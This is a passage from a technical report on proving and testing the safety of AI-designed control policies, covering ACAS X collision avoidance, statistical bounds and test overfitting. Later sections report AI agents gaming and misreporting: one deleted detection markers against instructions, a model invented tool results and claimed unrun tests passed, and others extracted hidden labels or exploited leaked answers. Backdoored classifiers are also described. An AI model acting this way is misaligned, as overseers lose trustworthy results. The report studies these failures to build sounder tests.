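The check found about 15 billion counterexamples, points where the table's advice fell outside its safe region although some other advice would have been safe. They made up 2.3% of all points if the pilot responded after 3 seconds, and 2.4% if the pilot responded at once. The remaining points, about 97.7%, include some where none of the available advice met the safety conditions, so they were not all safe.

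One counterexample shows how advice can cause the danger it is meant to prevent. Two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and approaching each other at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet a minute, while the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at the same rate. If both continue, they safely pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, still about 1,800 feet apart horizontally. But the table advises the pilot not to climb. The aircraft levels off about 155 feet higher, and the two nearly collide about 20 seconds after the advice, when the intruder descends to that altitude just as they meet.

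Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the development team began to improve those estimates. The work helped correct a real design before it entered service, although it did not prove the whole table safe.

Many of the other counterexamples came from a strict assumption. The 2015 comparison rejected any advice that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it forever, but ACAS X can issue new advice every second and often corrects itself. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proved a second set of regions that allow for one later correction. Across 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration, the number of counterexamples fell to between 31.6 million and 898.7 million, at most about 0.14% of the points. At another 11 to 14 billion points, no available advice met the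 conditions. Some of these points may be safe in practice, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary.

The researchers call this comparison a thorough test of the table, "but not a verification". They checked the points where the table stores scores, but real aircraft are almost always between those points. Interpolating between points can produce advice that is not the best choice at any of the surrounding points. The comparison also left out the adjustments that ACAS X makes in flight, for example when the ground is close.

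A shield would remove the need to check the table. Jeannin and colleagues suggested, as one of three ways to use their safe regions, that software could check each final piece of advice and replace it if it fell outside its region. This would give strong guarantees whenever the assumptions about the aircraft hold, but it would add another component to the system.

The assumption that the intruder flies straight was the hardest to defend, because another pilot who sees a collision coming is likely to manoeuvre. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removes it by treating the encounter as a game between two independent pilots. The paper proves that, from suitable starting positions, the pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near collision, whatever the intruder does within set limits. The intruder has to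 be less manoeuvrable than the pilot's own aircraft, since a more agile one could force a collision. This is still weaker than a proof about ACAS X in service, because it establishes only that a safe response exists. The table still has to recommend that response, and the pilot has to carry it out.

The table comparisons examined run 13, a development version of ACAS X. RTCA, which writes US avionics standards, later published a standard for ACAS Xa in 2018 and one for ACAS Xu in 2020, so the comparisons' counts do not describe the tables in the published standards. The safe regions don't depend on any version of the table, and engineers can use them to check a new one.

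### Neural-network versions

The tables take up a lot of memory, and certified aircraft computers have little to spare, so researchers have trained neural networks to imitate the tables. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues count about 50 simple properties that earlier researchers verified on ACAS Xu networks, such as giving no alert when the intruder is distant and much slower. These networks and properties have become a standard benchmark for verification tools. Julian and Kochenderfer describe such properties as "only sanity checks", because a network could satisfy all of them and still guide an aircraft into a collision over several decisions.

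To prove safety over a whole encounter, Julian and Kochenderfer built two simplified systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS. They call these notional examples inspired by early versions of ACAS X, so the results don't cover the standard system. The VerticalCAS networks reduced a 1.22 GB table to 103 KB and gave the same advice as the table 94.9% of the time. That agreement is weak evidence of safety, because the other 5.1% could include the decisions that matter most.

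For the proof, they divided the possible situations into 653,600 cells. A verification tool calculated all the advice the networks could give in each cell, which took about 5.5 hours of processor time. They then started from all situations at the edge of the system's range and calculated, second by second, which cells the aircraft could reach, until the set of reachable cells stopped changing. No cell in that set was a near collision, so the networks were safe for all later times under the model, which assumes that the intruder flies level.

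They then relaxed the model to find out where the proof would fail. The proof held when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, with a smallest separation of 101 feet against a limit of 100, but failed at 6. The networks may still be safe at that value, because the method overestimates the range of states the aircraft can reach.

A 3-second delay in the pilot's response exposed a different problem. If the intruder is slightly higher, the network advises a descent. But a pilot who is still following earlier advice may climb past the intruder, and the network then reverses its advice. Because the pilot is always acting on old advice, the two aircraft can stay close until they nearly collide. Adding a simple rule that prevents more than one reversal made the proof hold again.

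The safety proof for HorizontalCAS was more fragile. It worked for an aircraft flying slightly faster than the intruder, with both following tightly limited turns, but failed when those limits were loosened slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks to alert more often, and could then prove safety under slightly looser limits. They could not prove it when the two aircraft flew at the same speed, or when position estimates could be wrong by up to 5%.

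The cooling network would be harder to check in this way because it is much larger. Each VerticalCAS network has about 2,900 weights, by its published dimensions, and the cooling network has roughly a thousand times as many, though it also has only three inputs. A shield is the easier option for the 32°C limit.

### What can go wrong outside the proof

Engineers can only prove a property that they can state precisely. This is unusually easy for ACAS X, because distances in feet define a near collision. It is much harder for a self-driving car that has to identify pedestrians at a crossing. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) translates part of that requirement into a rule about the boxes that the software draws around people in an image. No box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest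 box that contains the whole pedestrian. Engineers can check this rule, but a proof of it would not cover the most serious failure, missing a pedestrian entirely, because there would be no box to measure. They need further rules for missed pedestrians.

The cooling operator has a milder version of this problem. "The room stays below 32°C" refers to a single temperature, but a hall has warm and cool spots. If one rack of servers overheats in a corner while the average stays at 26°C, the servers fail even though the invariant holds. The operator would need to state a limit for each rack and place thermometers to check it.

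The thermometers also have to be accurate. If the sensor reads 1°C low, the shield starts the backup when the true temperature is 31°C, and the room can reach 33°C even if it warms exactly as fast as the engineers assumed. The engineers can allow for a known maximum error by starting the backup earlier, but they can't choose a sensible margin for a thermometer that has come loose and is hanging in front of a cold-air vent.

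An explicit proof, like a written assurance case, at least lets the operator see what to measure again after any change to the hall: the warming rate, the backup's starting time and the accuracy of the thermometer.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying the same method to AI systems in general. The framework has a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. In the server hall, the world model consists of the maximum warming rate and the backup's starting time, the specification is the 32°C limit, and the proof is the 30°C calculation.

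The main argument for the proposal is that a proof, unlike testing, can cover situations that nobody has tried. Checking a proof is also usually far easier than finding one, so an AI system that nobody trusts could write the proof and a small, well-understood program could check it. Where certainty isn't possible, the proposal also allows weaker guarantees, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm.

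Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that a strong guarantee about the physical world requires an equally strong model and measurements. He argued that the systems involved in the most concerning threats, such as engineered diseases, are far too complex to model this well. On this view, better theorem provers will not help much, because the difficulty is in obtaining the model and measurements that a proof assumes.

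ACAS X partly supports both sides. The physics of two aircraft is simple and well understood, and seven numbers describe an encounter. Even so, the first proofs assumed that the intruder flew straight, and the later proofs still limited how it could manoeuvre. A world model for a general-purpose assistant would have to include how people react to what it writes, and nobody has equations for that. But the work on ACAS X also found a real fault in a table too large for anyone to inspect. Supporters can fairly say that proof is useful even when it falls well short of a guarantee, and that test results also depend on assumptions about the world.

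Since 2024, proofs have become easier to produce and reuse. Prebet and Platzer developed a way to reuse a system's safety proof for a new version by proving that the new version can reach only states the old one could. With it, they cut part of the ACAS X proof from over 200 steps to 16. The method does not directly cover new behaviour, which a successor policy will often add. The machine-checked proofs for Burgelin and colleagues' AI-designed protocols concern messages between computers, which are much easier to model than people. These advances address the complaint that proof takes too much labour, but they do little to resolve Dickson's objection about the model.

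*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI system without goals of its own that would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm, and block the action if the probability is too high. This works like a shield with a learned model in place of a proved one. It would lose the certainty of a proof but could cover harms that nobody can express in temporal logic. Someone would need evidence that the estimates are accurate, including for actions unlike any in the training data.

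Much of the disagreement is about how many valuable uses of AI need only a narrow interface. The 30°C proof needs only a small model because the network can only set fans and valves. If it could also email the building's staff, the model would have to include the staff, and the proof would be infeasible.

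## Performance guarantees on defined tasks

A shield can keep the hall below 32°C, but the operator needs data to determine whether the network will save energy in July and how often it would overheat the hall without the shield. A performance guarantee is a claim based on that data, with a stated chance of error.

### The form of the claim

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) gives the standard form of the claim:

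Pr( V(successor) ≥ V(incumbent) − ζ ) > 1 − δ

V is a policy's expected score, its average over the tasks in the operating domain, weighted by how often each task arises. The margin ζ (zeta) is the loss the operator will tolerate, and δ (delta) is the upper limit on the chance that misleading data produce a successor that falls short by more than ζ.

This probability refers to the data, so a δ of 5% means that the procedure would mislead at most one in 20 operators who each gathered their own data. It doesn't mean that the network works on 95% of days.

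*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a successor can meet the "improvement" guarantee without improving on the incumbent, because ζ is a slack term. An operator who wants a reason to switch can set ζ below zero, which requires a gain of at least |ζ|.

A claim about an average often needs little data. Suppose the cooling network's daily saving averaged 12% in April, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If the days were independent, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that the long-run average saving in similar weather is at least 10.4%.

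Detecting rare failures takes far more data. If the network let the hall go above 32°C on one day in 1,000, a 30-day trial would have a 97% chance of showing no breach. A few breaches would also barely change the average score. The operator therefore needs a separate claim about how often breaches happen.

### What a clean record supports

Let *p* be the chance of a breach on any one day, and suppose that the days are independent. The chance of *n* days in a row without a breach is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% upper bound on *p*, find the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

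(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

After 3,000 test days without a breach, the upper bound on the breach rate is 3/3,000, or about 0.1% a day. For an operator with 100 similar halls, which together run for 36,500 hall-days a year, that rate would mean about 36 breaches a year. The test doesn't rule out that many, though the true number may be zero. Lowering the bound to one breach a year across all the halls would take about 109,500 days without a breach, which is 300 years in one hall or three years in all 100. The April trial lasted only 30 days, so its upper bound is about 9.5% a day.

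*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that "95% confidence" in such a claim means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what the assessor believed before the test.

The assumption of independent days can fail badly. The operator could collect 3,000 hall-days in one month by running the network in 100 halls at once, but halls in the same region share the same 30 days of weather. If breaches depend mainly on the weather, the record is worth closer to 30 independent days than 3,000, and the bound returns to about 9.5%. Self-driving cars raise a similar problem, because one decision affects the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle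 Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) says a vehicle monitor's successive decisions are at best approximately independent.

Safeguards can also make a record harder to interpret. When a monitor makes a car brake, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. In the server hall, if the shield starts the backup at 30°C, a year without a breach is evidence about the network and the shield together. To learn about the network alone, engineers have to use a model of the hall to estimate what would have happened without the backup. The log also needs to distinguish between types of failure. Salako and Muhammad show that when assessors have only a classifier's total failure count, with false alarms and missed dangers combined, they can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be conservative.

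### Credit for prior confidence

Bloomfield and Rushby's even odds after a clean record and 115,000 years of testing for aircraft apply when assessors know nothing else about the system. The aircraft testing would still take more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

The even odds assume that every failure rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before the trial. The chance that *n* clean days are followed by another *n* is then (n + 1)/(2n + 1). For the April trial, this is 31/61, or 51%.

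Assessors often know more than this, but rarely enough to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference works with such partial knowledge. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that a failure rate is below one in 1,000. The method uses the prior distribution that gives the most pessimistic result among all those that fit this statement.

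A short calculation shows how much prior confidence contributes. Suppose assessors are 95% confident that a system has no faults, and know nothing about how often it would fail if it had one. Let *x* be the chance that a faulty system gets through the trial without failing. If the trial is clean, the chance of ten more clean periods of the same length is:

(0.95 + 0.05x¹¹) / (0.95 + 0.05x)

The most pessimistic value of *x* is about 0.78, which gives 96.4%. This is why Bloomfield and Rushby can extend a clean record tenfold. But the trial adds little, since the assessors were already 95% confident. With 50% initial confidence, the same calculation gives a guarantee of only about 60%. With no initial confidence, the formula becomes x¹⁰, which can be arbitrarily close to zero.

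### Staged release

Staged release further reduces the evidence needed at the start, because that evidence only has to cover the first stage of use, not the system's whole lifetime. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system whose first year of use totals 100,000 hours across a few copies. With the tenfold credit, 10,000 hours of testing are enough for that year. The first year of operation then provides evidence to support more use in the second year. According to Salako and Muhammad, Bishop and colleagues have formalized this method for self-driving cars.

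If the cooling network qualified for the credit, its 30 clean days would support another 300 hall-days, for example 30 days in ten halls. If those were also clean, the total of 330 clean hall-days would support 3,300 more, enough to run all 100 halls for 33 days.

A decision policy produced by an AI research agent probably doesn't qualify for a performance guarantee, because nobody understands its design well enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the same warning about AI components in general. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) goes further, stating that self-driving car software cannot be expected to be free of faults because it relies on imperfect machine learning.

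The operator can still make a weaker prior claim about the failure rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that fairly high prior confidence in a vehicle's reliability could reduce the required testing to a feasible level. For the cooling network, such confidence might come from the records of similar networks in similar halls. The incumbent's clean record is a poor substitute. Researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to carry evidence across a software update, but they assume the update is an improvement, and the operator doesn't yet know whether a network trained from scratch is one.

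Releasing the network in stages is still sensible even if the first hall's record provides little evidence about the others, because a breach in one hall does less damage than the same breach in 100.

### Learning from the incumbent's logs

Live trials expose a real hall to an unproven policy. Methods for safe policy improvement try to avoid this by estimating the new policy's performance from records of the current one.

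In 2015, Thomas and colleagues developed an influential version based on importance weighting. Suppose the incumbent picks high fan speed 25% of the time in some situation, and the successor would pick it 75% of the time. Each logged decision to use high speed then counts three times, and each decision to use low speed counts one third. The weighted average estimates how the successor would have scored. To allow for luck in the data, the operator calculates a statistical lower bound on the improvement and switches only if it is above zero.

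For a sequence of decisions, the weight of an episode is a product of such ratios, one for each step:

W = [π(a₁) / μ(a₁)] × [π(a₂) / μ(a₂)] × … × [π(a_T) / μ(a_T)]

Here π(a) is the successor's probability of choosing the logged action, given everything it has observed so far, and μ(a) is the incumbent's.

This product can become very large. Suppose the incumbent chooses at random between two settings at each step, and the successor always takes one of them. After 20 steps, which is 100 minutes in the server hall, a logged episode that matches the successor's choices has a weight of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and every other episode has a weight of zero. Only about one episode in a million is informative, and one hall would take about 200 years to produce one. For a whole day of 288 steps, a matching episode has a weight of about 5 × 10⁸⁶.

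The actual incumbent is even less useful, because a hand-written controller usually makes the same choice whenever it gets the same readings, so its logs contain no evidence about any other choice. *The Certification Exponent* (Wang, 2026) proves that when the successor takes actions missing from the logs, it can be certified only if it would beat the incumbent even with the worst possible score for those actions. In 40 randomly generated problems with missing actions, certification was impossible in 26, although the successor was better in 18 of those 26.

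Better statistical methods can't remove this limit. Wang shows that any procedure with a false-approval chance of at most δ needs, on average, at least ln(1/δ)/K* logged episodes. K* measures how quickly the procedure can use the logs to distinguish the true situation from the most similar one in which the successor is no better. With δ at 5%, the numerator is about 3, the same number as in the rule of three. K* cannot exceed the share of logged episodes that the successor could have produced, times a term that depends on the policies' scores. When that share is one in a million, K* is usually tiny.

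Some problems are much easier, and better methods help with those. On one test problem, Wang's lower limit was 334 episodes, and a new procedure typically needed 440. Across the experiments, several older types of certificate needed 9 to 52 times as many episodes as the new procedure, or failed. An operator can reduce the number of episodes needed by making assumptions about the environment, but Wang proves that a false assumption can raise the chance of a wrong approval far above δ.

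The calculation also shows why it helps if a successor stays close to the incumbent. If the incumbent takes the successor's preferred action 95% of the time, about 36% of 20-step episodes match, each with a weight of only 2.8. Laroche and colleagues used a related idea in 2019 to design SPIBB, which counts how often each action appears in the logs for each state. The new policy may depart from the incumbent where the count is high enough, and it copies the incumbent's probabilities elsewhere.

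SPIBB needs a narrow interface, with few possible actions. With 20¹² possible outputs and 105,120 decisions in a year, almost every action in the server hall would have a count of zero, and the new policy would be the same as the incumbent. With the menu of 40 cooling modes and, say, ten temperature bands, there are only 400 combinations. If the incumbent varied its choices evenly, each would appear about 260 times a year. Even then, *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* describes the data needed for a full guarantee as substantial.

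### When conditions change after the test

All these bounds apply only to the conditions that produced the data. If 5% of the 3,000 clean test days were hot, the operator has only 150 hot days, and the rule of three gives a bound of about 2% a day for hot weather. If every day in July is hot, 100 halls could have about 60 breaches that month. The 0.1% bound was correct for the mix of weather in the test, but July's mix is different. The April trial contained no hot days, so it gives no bound for them.

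One measured example comes from cache replacement policies, which decide what data a processor discards when its fast memory is full. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these policies in a study of an AI agent that designs new ones. A simple policy called LRU discards the data that has gone unused for longest. Mockingjay, the best earlier human design, made a simulated processor 7.0% faster than LRU did on a standard set of programs called SPEC 2006, but 9.5% slower on recordings of Google's own workloads.

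The second test also used four processor cores instead of one. But Gupta and colleagues report that Mockingjay does well on SPEC with several cores too, so the workload is the more likely cause of the reversal. They attribute it to features of Google's programs, such as frequent switching between tasks. Even a statistically perfect guarantee based on SPEC could have led Google to choose a policy worse than the simplest alternative.

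The agent then designed a policy for the Google workloads that was 8.2% faster than LRU, compared with 2.9% for the best earlier policy. However, it developed and tested the policy on the same 11 workloads, using longer recordings for the final test. The result is good evidence that the policy works well on those workloads, but weaker evidence that it would work well on others.

A common remedy is to develop policies on more varied data. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of AI-driven searches for better computer systems, recommends this. It reports that a scheduling policy did worse on unseen workloads when the search had used only one pattern of machine availability. But the appendix it cites compares searches using 3% and 100% of the training data, and describes the resulting curves as similar. The advice is reasonable, although that experiment gives it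 little support.

The operator's simplest precaution is to make a separate claim for each temperature band and use the network only in bands with enough test days. For hot bands, this means waiting for hot weather or heating a test hall.

### When the simulator is wrong

Simulation allows a policy to be tested on hot days in April. It is also much faster than live testing, which is why most of the searches Cheng and colleagues describe rely on it. But a million simulated days without a failure only show that the policy works in the simulator's model of the hall, which may differ from the real hall.

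*Deep SPI* (2025) includes this problem in the guarantee for policies trained with a learned model of the environment. The margin ζ grows in proportion to:

L_R/γ + K_V × L_P

L_R is the model's error in predicting scores, and L_P is its error in predicting the next state. K_V reflects how strongly future scores depend on the state, and γ is the discount on future rewards. The full margin also grows as the successor's choices differ more from the incumbent's, because data from the incumbent show the model's accuracy only in situations that the incumbent visits.

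Such a formula covers errors that engineers can estimate, but not a missing mechanism that nobody has noticed. ChampSim, the processor simulator that Gupta and colleagues used, had such a flaw. If a policy sent a write past the last-level cache, the data disappeared instead of going to main memory, which saved time that a real processor would have spent. ChampSim included a check for this, but the compiler removed it when engineers built the simulator for speed. One of the agent's policies used the flaw and appeared to beat Mockingjay by 3% to 4%. Longer simulations would only have measured this false gain more precisely. Search makes such errors more likely to matter because it favors candidates whose scores benefit from a flaw.

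The same limit applies to rare failures. A million simulated days without a breach give an upper bound of three breaches per million days. Now suppose the engineers think there is a 1% chance that the simulator omits something that would cause a breach on one day in 100. This possibility adds 0.01 × 0.01, or 100 breaches per million days, to the expected rate. That is about 33 times the statistical bound, and further simulation will not reduce it.

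Cheng and colleagues suggest testing in stages, from quick approximate models to detailed simulators and finally the real system. Gupta and colleagues did part of this, scoring candidates on short simulations and then running the promising ones for up to a billion instructions, which could take more than 12 hours per program. Some gains from the short runs disappeared in the longer ones. The operator could use a fast simulator to discard most networks, replay recorded heatwaves for the rest, and save live trials for one or two.

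### Testing many candidates

An AI research agent can produce thousands of candidates, so some bad ones may pass a strict test by luck. Suppose each of 1,000 bad candidates has a 0.1% chance of passing, and the results are independent. The chance that at least one passes is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Average scores have a similar problem. Suppose 300 cooling networks all truly save 10%, but random error in their simulated scores has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best score will typically be almost 13%, so choosing the network with the highest score overstates the savings by nearly three points.

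One solution is to make each test stricter. To keep the total chance of a false pass below 5% across 1,000 candidates, each test can have at most a 0.005% chance of a false pass. In the derivation of the rule of three, this replaces ln 0.05 with ln 0.00005, so the bound becomes about 9.9/n. Each candidate would then need 9,900 clean days, instead of 3,000, to support a bound of 0.1% a day. Testing 1,000 candidates instead of one therefore makes each test only about 3.3 times as long, and the method works even if the results are not independent.

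*SNPL* (2025) refines this approach. It first narrows the candidates while limiting how much the choice depends on chance features of the data, then calculates lower bounds that hold for all the remaining candidates together. If none qualifies, it returns the incumbent. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) also returns the incumbent unless a joint lower bound shows an improvement, but its guarantee is asymptotic, meaning it becomes exact only as the amount of data grows without limit. In a small trial, the actual error rate could be higher than the stated one.

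The other solution is to choose a policy with one set of data and test it with another. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) splits its data this way before comparing a new policy with the baseline. The April trial of the cooling network also kept selection and testing separate. The agent had trained several hundred networks and chose the best one in simulation before the trial began, so the 30-day trial tested only that one.

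This protection lasts only while the test data remain new to the search. If the network had failed in April, the operator might have asked for another and tested it on a replay of the same 30 days. If ten bad networks each have an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass. The operator has to count every attempt, including those the agent made before reporting its result.

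## Policies designed to pass the acceptance test

A bad policy can pass an acceptance test by luck or because the research agent's search found a flaw in the test. The search can find a flaw without anyone intending it, as when an agent's cache policy gained speed from a bug in the ChampSim simulator. An agent may also learn how the test works and design candidates around it. Or the agent, or a person who controls it, may want the policy to do harm later and hide the harmful behaviour from the test. Each situation needs a different defence.

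A search could accidentally exploit the position of the server hall's thermometer. Suppose one fan blows on the thermometer, so that running it harder makes the reading 2°C lower than the temperature at the servers, and that the hall needs 4% less cooling energy for each degree warmer it runs. A network that favours this fan can let the servers run 2°C warmer without changing the reading. About 8 of its 12 percentage points of savings then come from the thermometer's position. If the simulator models the airflow, the search can find this policy just by trying different fan speeds and keeping those that score best.

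### An agent that removed the evidence

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a clear case of this. Its system improves coding agents, which are programs built around a fixed language model. In every round, the system picks an agent from an archive, the agent edits its own code, and a benchmark scores the new version. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%.

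A separate experiment used the system to fix a fault in the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and a made-up result as plain text without running the tool. In one log, it reported that six software tests had passed, although it had run none of them.

To detect invented tool use, the researchers had the agent's program insert markers into the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three tasks and could earn up to 1 point per task for avoiding invented tool use, or up to 2 if it also used tools in every call to the model.

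After 150 rounds, the best genuine solution averaged 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool use and then tried to stop the model from inventing tool results, for example by deleting invented results from the output. Another agent reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers from the logging code, despite an instruction not to change them. The detector relied on those markers, so the model could still invent tool results without being detected.

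The agent's comment on the change reads "Use structured format instead of text markers", which sounds like routine tidying. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent understood how the change would affect its score, but the result would have been the same either way, because the system rewards a high score whatever the reason for it.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agents during self-modification. They report that this kind of exploitation happened more often when the functions were visible, but give no figures. Hiding the functions didn't prevent it, because the agents could still edit the code that produced the detector's evidence. For the same reason, the cooling operator should take temperatures from thermometers and logs that neither the network nor the research agent can alter.

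### How much hiding the tests helps

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) provides a more controlled comparison, using coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to near zero, but it also lowered performance on the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored that performance and stopped them from rewriting the tests, but they could still cheat by, for example, writing code that handles only the tested cases.

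*Shortcutting the Fix* (September 2026), a more recent study, examined agents that look for leaked answers. It compared an ordinary prompt with one that told agents to solve the task independently. The ranges below span the results across the models tested.

| Benchmark | Attempts to exploit leaked solutions, ordinary prompt | Attempts when told to solve independently |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 58.7–91.0% | 9.4–14.2% |
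| DeepSWE | 55.5–89.1% | 0.9–10.3% |

Stricter prompts did not always lower task performance, so a plain instruction is a precaution with little downside, but it is much weaker than an enforced limit. The remaining attempts are frequent enough to matter when an agent makes hundreds of them, and the agent that removed the markers had also received an instruction.

### Agents that learn from the results

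An agent that never sees the test's code can still learn about the test from its results. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues that Anthropic published in April 2026, describes how this happened. The researchers gave nine AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it matched a model trained on correct labels. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, whereas two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods.

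The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' workspace but let the agents submit predictions to a remote scorer as often as they liked. The agents extracted the labels of the five test examples they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. They also trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest. On a coding task, they ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which bypassed the research problem.

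The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block them. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions across hundreds of hours of work. Wen and colleagues recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. One of the top ideas gained 0.5 points on Anthropic's production training system, a difference within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect their own implementation was partly to blame, so the result doesn't prove the idea was worthless.

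Even a pass-or-fail result reveals something about the test. Suppose the operator tests every network on the same summer, chosen from 1,000 recorded ones, and keeps the choice secret. Each result carries at most one bit, but ten results can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. An agent with suitable networks to submit could therefore identify the summer after ten submissions, and an exact energy score might reveal it after one. The operator can prevent this by drawing a different summer for each test and keeping some summers for a final test whose results the agent never sees.

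### A candidate that defeats any perfect test

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic test can be perfect if candidates are unrestricted programs. In their setup, the test reads two programs, the incumbent and the candidate, and always finishes with an answer of "accept" or "reject". A perfect test would be sound, accepting only improvements, and complete, accepting every improvement.

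The proof of their Theorem 1 uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if, when given the input 0, it eventually stops and outputs 1. Otherwise it scores 0. Take an incumbent that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Then:

1. Suppose that a perfect test exists.
2. Write a candidate that contains the test's code and can refer to its own code. A standard result, Kleene's recursion theorem, guarantees that such a program exists.
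3. When the candidate runs, it applies the test to itself and the incumbent. If the answer is "accept", it outputs 0. If the answer is "reject", it outputs 1.
4. If the test accepts the candidate, the candidate scores 0. This is no better than the incumbent, so the test is not sound.
5. If the test rejects the candidate, the candidate scores 1. This is an improvement, so the test is not complete.
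6. The test always gives one of these answers, and both are wrong. So no perfect test exists.

The argument also works for more realistic scores. It needs only a score that depends on how a program behaves, and two possible behaviours with different scores. The candidate then uses the lower-scoring behaviour if the test accepts it and the higher-scoring one if the test rejects it.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to Rice's theorem, the 1953 result that no program can decide any non-trivial question about the behaviour of all programs. Their Theorem 2 goes further by covering an easier task. The test only has to find one improvement in a list, if the list contains any, rather than judge every candidate, and it may use the code that generates the list.

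This is also impossible in general. Suppose the list contains one self-referential candidate and otherwise only copies of the incumbent. The candidate runs the search on its own list, then outputs 0 if the search chose it and 1 if not. If the search chooses the candidate, the candidate scores 0 and is no better than the incumbent. If it chooses a copy of the incumbent, that isn't an improvement either. If it chooses nothing, it misses the candidate, which scores 1.

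Adding randomness to the test doesn't help. Suppose a test flips coins and gives the wrong answer at most a third of the time. A second program could follow every possible sequence of flips, calculate the exact chance that the test accepts, and accept whenever that chance is at least half. This second program would be a perfect test without randomness, which Theorem 1 rules out.

Keeping the test secret makes the bad candidate harder to build, but the candidate still exists. Secrecy also becomes less effective if the agent can learn from the results, as happened in the study by Wen and colleagues. Denying the agent any knowledge of the test or feedback from it blocks the self-referential construction, but severely restricts a system that is supposed to improve through trial and error.

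### Tests that can still be trusted

The theorems rule out a test that is both sound and complete for all programs, but a test can still be sound if it rejects some improvements. For example, it can accept a candidate only when the agent supplies a proof of improvement that a fixed program can check. Moser and colleagues show that any such test misses infinitely many improvements. The cooling operator may reasonably accept losing some energy savings when the test rejects a better network, because accepting a worse one could damage the servers.

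Both guarantees hold again if the operator limits what the test has to evaluate. Theorem 3 sets a maximum number of candidates, a time limit for generating each one and a time limit for running each one. The test runs them all and returns the first that beats the incumbent within the limits, so it will find such a candidate if one exists.

The self-referential trick fails under these limits. The bad candidate has to run the whole test inside itself, and the test includes running candidates for up to the full time limit. The test therefore takes longer than any one candidate is allowed to run, so the bad candidate times out and scores 0.

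For the server hall, the operator could run 300 networks through a simulated year:

300 × 105,120 = 31.5 million decisions

At one millisecond per decision, this takes just under nine hours. If any of the 300 uses less energy than the incumbent in that simulated year without breaching the limit, the operator is certain to find one that does. The cooling network also can't run the acceptance test internally, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic on three readings. Theorem 1 is a greater concern for agents that write and run arbitrary programs.

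But the recovered guarantee covers only the bounded score. If that score used the misplaced thermometer's reading, a network that exploits the thermometer would pass legitimately. Moser and colleagues also show that a series of accepted updates can raise the bounded score while true performance falls.

The theorems cover only tests that are programs guaranteed to finish, so they don't apply to a test that consults a person. Moser and colleagues see this as a reason to base some decisions on information from outside the automated loop. But this limit doesn't show that people judge candidates well, and an agent can learn to satisfy human reviewers too.

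### Hidden backdoors

If the producer means harm, even a careful inspection may find nothing. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a loan classifier. The classifier is accurate on every test the bank runs, but the company has planted a backdoor in it. Using a secret key, the company can work out how to get any application approved by changing a few digits.

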